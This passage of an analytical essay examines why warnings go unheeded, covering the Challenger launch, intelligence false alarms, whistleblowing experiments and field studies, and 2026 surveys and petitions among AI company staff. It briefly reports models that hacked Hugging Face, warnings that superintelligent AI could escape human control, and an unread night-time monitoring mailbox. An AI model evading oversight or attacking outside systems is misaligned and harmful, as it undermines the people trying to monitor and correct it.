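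False alarms also reduce the credibility of the people who raise them. According to Betts, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wrongly expected one in May, and afterward found that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. In October he was right to expect an attack, but he failed to persuade his colleagues before Egypt and Syria attacked.

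His colleagues were entitled to learn something from the false alarm in May, but not much. If warnings that are right one time in 12 are worth acting on, his colleagues should have expected a single false alarm. A correct warning will also look like a mistake if the enemy notices the preparations and calls off the attack.

An analyst who knows all this may delay the warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, models an analyst who can alert a leader now or wait for better information. The choice depends partly on what the analyst thinks the leader wants. Waiting makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time to respond. A leader who punishes false alarms therefore tends to hear about real dangers later.

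### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers had recommended against the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published testimony from the engineers and the managers who overruled them, so the failure of this warning is documented in unusual detail.

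The shuttle's boosters were made of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Neither organisation had expected the gas to touch the rings. After gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and later damaged others, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

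The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance* (University of Chicago Press) describes how each instance of damage led engineers and managers to redefine a departure from their predictions as an acceptable risk. They had technical reasons for doing so. In one test, a ring sealed even with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the damage from the 1981 flight. But in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in another type of joint, where the latest analysis had predicted at most 0.070 inches. The Presidential Commission found no mention of that discrepancy in the top-level review before a later flight.

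The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return encouraged managers to relax their standards a little. Safe returns are evidence of safety, but weak evidence when the number of flights is small. The shuttle program had completed 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still be about 38%.

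Warnings also became weaker as they moved up the hierarchy. After the coldest flight so far, at 53°F in January 1985, an 18-page briefing mentioned that low temperature made leaks past the rings more likely. For the top-level review, staff cut this to a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Marshall formally barred further launches until the problem was dealt with, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the bar six times in a row, and senior NASA officials did not know the bar existed.

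On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal too slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. NASA's staff asked him to quantify the concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objections. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

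Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

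Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. Under the normal burden of proof, the threshold for stopping a launch is low, because a modest chance of disaster is enough. The people on the call reversed that burden, which raised the threshold to nearly 100%. Feynman pointed out that five of the joints held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that he and his colleagues could argue that the risk was rising significantly, but that nobody can prove a launch unsafe.

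The flight data would have supported the warning about the Challenger launch better than the people giving it realised. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, among which temperature seemed to make no difference. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven with damage. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results. Still, NASA and Thiokol had the records needed for this comparison before the launch, so they made a mistake by the standards of the time when they failed to make it.

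Investigators have disagreed about motive. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. The company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal, The Public's Radio reports. Vaughan at first also suspected "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After reading the original documents, she concluded that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures and had sincerely come to see the risk as acceptable.

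Both explanations can be partly right. Commercial pressure may explain the reversal that night, and normalisation may explain the years of flights before it. But they call for different remedies. Making managers personally liable might deter someone who knowingly risks other people's lives, but it would have little effect on a manager who sees no danger. An AI company that has released many misbehaving models without a disaster could likewise come to accept misbehaviour as normal. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, complained of similar pressure to launch.

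The officials who made the final decision never received the engineers' warning, so they did not dismiss it. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to pass it on to them. Four senior officials, including the launch director, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that he would not have launched if he had known, though he said this after the accident. When Reinartz asked on the call whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke, including Russell, who still regrets his silence.

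### Recognising a Cassandra

*Warnings* (2017), by former White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is about experts whose correct predictions of disaster went unheeded. The book calls them Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who could foresee the future but was never believed. Clarke and Eddy used cases such as Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's fraud to draw up criteria for spotting the next Cassandra. These cover the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics.

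Clarke and Eddy argue that a warning is easier to dismiss if the disaster has never happened before or sounds outlandish. Decision-makers are also more likely to fail to act if nobody is clearly responsible for the problem or if it is too complex for them to understand. Clarke and Eddy's typical Cassandra is a proven technical expert who reasons from data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm, but often does so in an anxious or off-putting way. Those who reject the warning may have a professional stake in the accepted view, or may assume that a prediction that has not yet come true never will.

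In one chapter, Clarke and Eddy apply the criteria to AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. Yudkowsky is a researcher who has warned for many years that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and destroy them. Many of the criteria fit, since no such disaster has happened, it sounds like science fiction, and few officials can judge the technical arguments. Clarke and Eddy say his warning deserves a serious hearing, which is a weaker claim than that he is right.

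The criteria are a useful list of bad reasons for ignoring someone, but they are less helpful for telling a true warning from a false one, because Clarke and Eddy chose their past cases from people who had turned out to be right. Many people whose warnings are wrong are also anxious, unconventional and able to cite plenty of data. If 80% of correct warners fitted the profile and 40% of mistaken ones did too, finding that Lena fits it would raise the chance that her project is flawed from 8.3% to about 15%. If both figures were 80%, it would not change the chance. Nobody can work out the real figures without also studying people whose warnings were wrong.

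### The warnings nobody remembers

The same objection applies to most of the history in this field. Investigators search the files after a disaster and nearly always find somebody who predicted it. They have no reason to search after a project that went well, so equally confident warnings that proved false go unnoticed. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred thought it had been more likely than those he had not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

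Successful warnings are missing too. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention", and that officials can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. The introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, a US Army War College publication, describes intelligence successes as far more numerous than failures. That may be true, but it is hard to check because successes attract so little attention.

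Judging a decision-maker fairly would require a log of every warning, written before anyone knew the outcome. Each entry would state what the analyst feared, how likely and harmful the analyst thought it was, what evidence the decision-maker saw, what the downsides of a delay were, and what the decision-maker did and why. Someone would later add the outcome. If the decision-maker heeded the warning, engineers would have to record whether they found a real flaw during the delay, because otherwise a prevented disaster would look the same as a false alarm. The log would also need to include projects that nobody flagged, to show how many flaws the analysts missed.

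Suppose the log contained 100 warnings that an executive had dismissed, and 4 of them were correct. If a flaw again does 20 times as much harm as a delay, the dismissals avoided 100 delays and caused as much harm as 80, so dismissing the warnings was reasonable as a policy. If 8 had been correct, the harm would have equaled that of 160 delays, and the policy would have been unreasonable. Newspapers would have several true stories about an executive who ignored a warning in both cases, so those stories alone couldn't show whether the policy was reasonable.

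Even 100 warnings would leave some doubt, because if each had a 4% chance of being correct, 8 or more would still prove correct about one time in 20. A frontier AI company may need years to collect that many comparable cases, and no log could contain enough catastrophes to show how well anyone predicts them. A log could show how well analysts predict smaller failures, such as a model bypassing its restrictions, but analysts who are good at that may not be good at predicting the worst dangers.

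The log would also contain only what people chose to enter. NASA already had a system for recording anomalies on each flight and reporting them to senior managers. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, told the Commission that the booster staff had not classified the damage to the O-rings as an anomaly, so they did not log it.

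## Experiments on whistleblowing and its protection

Records of whistleblowing leave out wrongdoing that nobody reported. In an experiment, researchers can see every act of wrongdoing and everyone who keeps quiet about it.

### Predicted and actual behaviour

In *Defying Unjust Authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo ordered participants to make increasingly hostile comments to a person who was secretly working with the researchers. Only 30% obeyed throughout. In an experiment the two psychologists published with a colleague in 2012, an experimenter asked 149 participants to write a message promoting an ethically dubious study of sensory deprivation. They could write it or refuse, but this time they could also report the study to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. In this experiment, 77% obeyed, 14% refused and 9% reported the study.

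The researchers asked 138 other people what they would do in that situation. Only 4% expected to obey. Far more expected to report the study than the 9% of actual participants who did.

Reporting took a few seconds and nobody's job was at stake, so fear of dismissal can't explain why so few people did it. Uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the researchers deliberately made the situation ambiguous. They found no significant personality differences between people who obeyed, refused and reported, but with only about 13 reporters they would probably have detected only large ones. The 9% reporting rate is not a general one, since the same two psychologists got much less obedience with a different set-up. For AI companies, the gap between predicted and actual behaviour matters more than the exact rate. If a company asks its evaluators whether they would report a danger, more of them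 will probably say yes than would actually report it.

### Rewards and public judgement

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, divided 471 participants in California into small firms and members of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team tasks meant to build loyalty. The manager could then break a "law" to double the firm's shared fund. This benefited the employees but took $1 from each of six members of the public. An employee could report the violation, which cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, the employee received a $5 reward for reporting.

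The researchers varied two other conditions. In some sessions the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. In some, the public also knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money. The table shows how many employees chose to report in each condition.

| Public knew of its losses | Public could judge | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
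| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four rows. Butler and colleagues speculate that one possible reason for the exception is that the money displaced a moral motive. Each percentage comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so chance may also have played a part.

Butler and colleagues found no sign that payment makes whistleblowers look greedy and so discourages people who care about their reputation, as critics of rewards worry. Employees seemed less willing to report when the public could judge them but did not know about the harm, perhaps because they expected to look disloyal. That fear was mostly mistaken, since more than 70% of the public's responses in those sessions were smiling faces and at most 11% were frowns.

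The employees had to say in advance what they would do if their manager broke the law. Only 8% of managers broke it, and a report took effect in just 3 of the 103 firms. Every report was true by design and automatically cost the manager money, so the experiment can't show whether rewards attract false reports or whether anyone would act on a true one.

### Protection and false reports

In an experiment reported in *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) put about 650 people at the University of Hamburg into groups of four, each with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could profit by breaking a rule, but doing so hurt the bystander. The employee saw whether the employer had broken the rule and could send a report. The prosecutor saw only the report and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth.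 The employer could then dismiss the employee.

In the version with protection, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had sent a report, even a false one. This gave the less productive employees a strong reason to lie, because employers could earn more by replacing them and almost always did so when they could.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
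| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who sent a report when there was no misconduct | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees who sent a report when there was no misconduct | 23% | 81% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

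Protection led to more true reports, but the prosecutors did not detect more of the misconduct, and employers did not break the rule less often.

The prosecutors' payoffs partly explain this. In the game, a prosecutor could expect to gain from investigating a report only if it had more than a two-in-three chance of being true. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, so investigating was worthwhile. With protection, only 58% were true, so a prosecutor who knew the odds and cared only about money would have ignored every report. False reports would have done less damage if investigations had been cheaper.

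But prosecutors also seem to have distrusted protected employees more than the facts justified. In another version of the game, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. False reports fell to 19% among the less productive employees and 5% among the others, while both groups still reported most real misconduct. About 76% of reports were true, a higher share than without protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of them. In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) had concluded that stricter protection would ease the problem. By 2020 they thought false reports could not fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance.

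Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend limiting protection to confirmed reports, because a real whistleblower might wait years for confirmation. They cite a German nurse who lost her job after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

The researchers also expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where lying can damage a person's reputation and job prospects. However, protection still raised false reports among less productive employees from 6% to 61% when replacement workers were no better than they were, so the problem did not depend entirely on employees being about to lose their jobs. Protection also had one clear benefit in this version, as it cut rule-breaking by employers with a less productive employee from 50% to 32%.

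Reports in the Hamburg experiment contained no evidence, so true and false reports looked the same. An evaluator who can attach monitoring logs is better able to show that a report is true. The employees also knew whether the employer had broken the rule, so every false report was a lie. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who are honestly mistaken, the main group a reasonable-belief test is meant to protect.

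### Who exposes corporate fraud

Outside the laboratory, employees play a large part in exposing fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. The media exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, 7%.

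Dyck and colleagues argue that employees are good at exposing fraud partly because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while an outsider has to look for it. Financial rewards also seem to matter. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries.

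Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care than elsewhere, which suggests that awards did not simply attract people with weak claims. The difference in employee whistleblowing also remained when they accounted for other features of the industries. Still, they had only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing in total, and health care may differ from other industries in ways they did not measure. They also could not count frauds that nobody discovered, or that a company corrected quietly after an internal warning.

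### Larger awards, and what whistleblowers lose

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) isolates the effect of money better. It examines more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012, when three appeals-court decisions strengthened the financial incentives for whistleblowers in some parts of the country but not in others. It compares how the number of lawsuits changed in the affected and unaffected districts.

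Larger incentives led to 6.9% more lawsuits. The government spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined a slightly larger share of cases. The share that ended in a settlement also rose slightly. This is evidence against a flood of worthless claims, though some companies may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of fighting it. Larger incentives also did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem inside the company, although employers often fear that awards will lead staff to bypass them.

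The whistleblowers said that after those internal warnings, their companies ignored the problem in most cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. These figures do not show how companies treat warnings in general, because people whose employers fixed the problem had much less reason to sue. They also leave out the companies' side.

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the 17 employees who had given their names said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. According to Dey and colleagues, whistleblowers reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases. The two studies roughly agree on how common retaliation is, but differ on how much lasting harm it does. Dyck and colleagues quote whistleblowers who would not do it again, and a lawyer who said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

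Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers and found that the average one had a new job within about a year. For 52% of them, the new job was as good as the old one or better. In a larger group, whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6%, or $6,500, lower than that of similar colleagues. At that rate, it would take more than 21 years for the lost income to exceed an expected award of about $140,000. These income figures are rough because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so a pay cut might not show up if the person didn't move.

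### Making it cheaper to speak

Unemployment benefits reduce the loss from dismissal, L in the earlier formula for when an employee will speak. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in these benefits in the United States, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This supports the idea that fear had kept people silent.

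Regulators such as OSHA, which enforces US workplace safety rules, increasingly issue press releases that promote their whistleblower programmes and describe how whistleblowers helped in past cases. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees often do not know about these programmes, doubt that regulators will investigate tips and fear retaliation. A press release costs little and could ease the first two problems, but it would not protect anyone from dismissal.

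### Internal hotlines

Few reports to an internal hotline might mean that a company has few problems, or that its staff are afraid to report them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary by the anti-corruption centre U4. Welch said in Security Magazine that companies with more reports were also more profitable.

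Welch describes these results as correlations, and they have at least two possible explanations. Hotlines may help managers fix problems before anyone sues. Or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, in which case a badly run company would gain little by adding a hotline. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines, so they exclude firms that had no hotline or used a competitor's. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as proof of safety. If an AI company receives no reports from its evaluators in a year, its board should find out whether they trust the hotline.

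### Where the laboratory and field results disagree

Both kinds of research suggest that people report more when the reward is higher or the cost of reporting is lower. The effect sizes are hard to compare because the California experiment raised employees' reward from nothing to twice the cost of reporting, while the appeals courts only improved existing incentives.

Results conflict on whether legal protection increases reporting. In Hamburg, protection greatly increased it, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate fraud, had any effect. The Hamburg employer could not dismiss a protected employee. An employer can break a real law, and the employee then has to spend time and money on a legal claim that may fail. The Hamburg results may therefore show the effect of perfect protection rather than that of most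 laws. Dyck and colleagues also had few employee cases, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The findings also conflict on false reports, which were common in Hamburg, whereas the studies of the False Claims Act found no sign that awards mainly attract bad claims. One likely reason is that a whistleblower under that Act receives an award only if the government recovers money, so a person who knows a claim is false has little reason to sue. The Hamburg employees gained protection just by sending a report. The studies of the Act are therefore weak evidence that job protection won't attract knowingly false reports.

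Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which also handles complaints under many whistleblower laws, dismissed 56% of the 27,921 cases it decided from 2006 to 2016. This figure does not show how many whistleblowers' warnings were wrong, because the cases were complaints about retaliation. An employee may have given a correct warning and still been unable to prove that they were fired for it.

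### How far the results apply to AI risk

In almost all of these studies, the wrongdoing broke a rule. Participants in the California experiment knew the manager had broken the law, and a hospital worker who sees false bills can be fairly sure they are illegal. Lena's unread mailbox breaks no law, so the closest parallel to her case is the sensory deprivation experiment, where participants had to decide for themselves whether something was wrong, and only 9% reported it.

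An investigation is also less likely to settle a dispute about AI. The Hamburg prosecutor always learned the truth, but an investigator at Lena's company could confirm only that nobody reads the alerts at night. People would still have to judge whether the model would ever do serious harm before morning. Limiting protection to confirmed reports worked well against lies in Hamburg, but it would leave most forecasts about AI unprotected.

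On the other hand, skilled evaluators are scarce, so most have little need to invent a danger to keep their jobs. Honest mistakes are probably the greater problem, and these studies did not measure how protection affects them. The Hamburg results still suggest that a company or regulator that strengthens protection should also pay for enough investigators to examine the extra reports. Otherwise, investigators may start to ignore true ones.

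Awards are harder to transfer because they usually come out of a fine or recovered money, and a legal but dangerous decision produces neither. Even when a fine is possible, the award may be too small for frontier AI staff. In the earlier example, Lena had an expected gain of $50,000 from speaking and an expected cost of $410,000. An expected award of $140,000, as in the False Claims Act cases, would raise the gain to only $190,000. If her report had a 10% chance of success, she would need an award of more than $3.6 million for her expected gain to exceed her expected cost. At a 30% share, that would require a fine of more than $12 million. Higher unemployment benefits would hardly matter to someone with $2 million in shares to lose.

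A company or government could instead pay for useful warnings from a fixed budget, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Someone would have to judge which warnings were useful, and a company might prefer the convenient ones. The rewards could also benefit people other than the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. Such rewards may suit staff who joined a company to prevent harm, but would not compensate them for losing their jobs.

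Because the field is small, an employer can sometimes guess who made a report even through an anonymous channel, for example if only three people knew about the fault. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel in which investigators address this by making their investigations depend less on reports. If they sometimes investigate without a report, an investigation no longer proves that somebody talked. An AI company could do the same by checking some projects at random. Mechtenberg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Reuben and Stephenson in which people reported misconduct less often in groups that had formed by choice. Misconduct may likewise be reported less often in safety teams whose members recruit their own friends.

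Auditors are the best comparison in these studies for outside assessors such as METR. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client at around the time the fraud came to light, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed by someone else. They found no significant evidence that the whistleblowing auditors gained new clients. An AI company can punish an assessor even more easily, by not inviting it to examine the next model.

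The same data suggest that a clear duty to look for wrongdoing may help. In October 2002, a new US standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed earlier that year after the Enron scandal, so auditors' fear of a similar fate may explain part of the increase.

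## Surveys, petitions and complaint counts

Students in Hamburg and hospital staff who sue over false bills may behave differently from evaluators at an AI company. Several groups have tried to find out what AI staff and government officials think about AI risk and how many of them speak up.

### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI, a non-profit that supports insiders, has opened an anonymous survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover which reporting channels staff know about, what stops people from using them and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not compare companies.

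It is hard to check who has answered an anonymous survey. AIWI relies partly on where it recruits people and on trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It also monitors how people move through the survey, although the same page promises that it collects no metadata. A nervous employee who notices the contradiction might leave. If the most frightened people stay away, the results will understate how common fear is. But people with a grievance have more reason to spend 15 minutes on the questions, which would overstate it. Even a large sample would not show which bias was stronger.

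AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders. *Call on AI Companies*, a post that urges companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The post gives these as examples, without percentages, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, so the interviews are better evidence that such fears exist than of how common they are.

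The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers outside the frontier companies, in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They readily identified risks in the systems they built, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. Telling these engineers about a hotline would not be enough if nobody who received their reports could change the product.

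### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the software company Hugging Face, employees of several frontier AI companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text. The employees warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

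Press reports have given different totals for the petition because people kept signing it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, 330 of them from OpenAI. The blogger Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed in a dispute (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that she and 1,385 others had signed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number from OpenAI at 394, who are included in the 1,386.

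Wang guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all frontier laboratory employees. Andrew Trask calculated lower shares on the evening of 28 July, using headcounts from LinkedIn, and thezvi published them:

| Employer | Signers | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

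If all 1,386 signers had worked at these three employers, they would have made up 5.3% of the headcount. The true share is lower, because some signers worked at Meta and smaller companies that the headcount leaves out. Wang's guess would be right only if there were about 13,900 to 17,300 frontier employees in total. She may have meant only researchers and engineers, but recruiters and sales staff signed too.

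Trask's percentages are also rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and the Google headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google. If so, the share at Google DeepMind was below 1.9%. Such errors can't easily explain why Anthropic's share was so much higher, since it had about a fifth of the three employers' staff but half of their signers. Its employees may have been more worried, or they may have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed.

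A signature on this petition is weak evidence of dissent, because many of the signers' employers agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both companies issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Lena could have signed alongside her chief executive and still been afraid to tell anyone about the unread mailbox.

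The signers also disagreed with each other. Jacob Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic in protest, had signed the same text as Amodei. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments from some signers. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depended on slowing down together.

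This breadth was partly deliberate. thezvi, who supports the petition, argues that it avoids any explicit account of the worst dangers in order to attract as many important signatures as possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the text played down the danger. Both may be right, since a blunter petition would probably have attracted fewer signatories but revealed more about what each of them believed.

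Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (nearly a quarter) did not give their names. They may have feared their managers, abuse from strangers or trouble with a future employer. It is even harder to tell why others did not sign. Some will have disagreed with the petition, and others been too busy, too cautious or unaware of it.

The petition shows that more than 1,000 employees were willing to endorse a public warning about their own industry, most of them by name. Schulman thought it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. That common knowledge could encourage witnesses who will speak only if others do, but it would help Lena less, because none of the signers has said anything about her monitor.

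An earlier letter came closer to open dissent. In early 2026, nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed it to support the limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had defended in failed negotiations with the Pentagon. The letter appeared hours after Altman announced OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, according to Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*. About four times as many OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier. This may be because people find it easier to sign something their employer supports, but the two texts also dealt with different subjects. The earlier letter also partly matched Altman's public position, since he had said that week that OpenAI would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

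### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It had sent 350 invitations, for a response rate of about 32%. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and this group typically had about ten years' experience. The institute kept the answers confidential and offered each person $150.

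The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. One in four respondents put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Of the respondents who answered both of the optional questions, 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. Respondents could fall in this group without expecting a catastrophe. An official who puts the risk at 2% and would accept 1% counts towards the 61%, while one who puts it at 20% and would accept 30% does not. The 61% also includes officials whose estimate equals the level they would accept, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues go further than this result when they write in one passage that most experts think the risk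 already exceeds their own threshold.

The sample was not representative. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. As a result, 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people with a particular interest in those risks. People who ignored the invitation may have been less worried. If all 111 respondents had answered both questions, and 40% of the other 239 people invited would have put the risk at or above their threshold, the figure for everyone invited would be 47%, less than a majority.

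The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a project partner, has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The survey results partly support this, because they include views that do not suit a campaign against AI. For example, 78% named cybersecurity and defence capabilities among the functions that could benefit most from AI, and one respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk".

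The survey covered what would happen to a warning, but did not measure whether officials felt free to dissent. Respondents said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign that humans were losing control of AI, and that clear thresholds for turning an identified risk into action were lacking. In the earlier formula for when an employee will speak, this lowers p, the chance that a report will work. An official who has never been threatened may therefore stay silent because nobody they could tell is able to act.

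### Surveys of federal employees

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed them about whistleblowing in 1992 and 2010. In both surveys, about a third of those who believed others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisal or threats of it. In 2010, respondents also said they cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. The 1981 survey of federal employees that Near and Miceli cite had a similar result.

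That third leaves out people who reported wrongdoing but stayed unidentified, and they were harder to punish, so it is not the retaliation rate among everyone who reported. It also depends on what employees believed. Some may have mistaken an ordinary bad review for reprisal, and others may not have recognised a missed promotion as one. The sample excluded anyone who had already left the government, including people whose agencies had forced them out. The questions were about illegal or wasteful activities, and an analyst who thinks a lawful AI programme is dangerous may get a worse reception.

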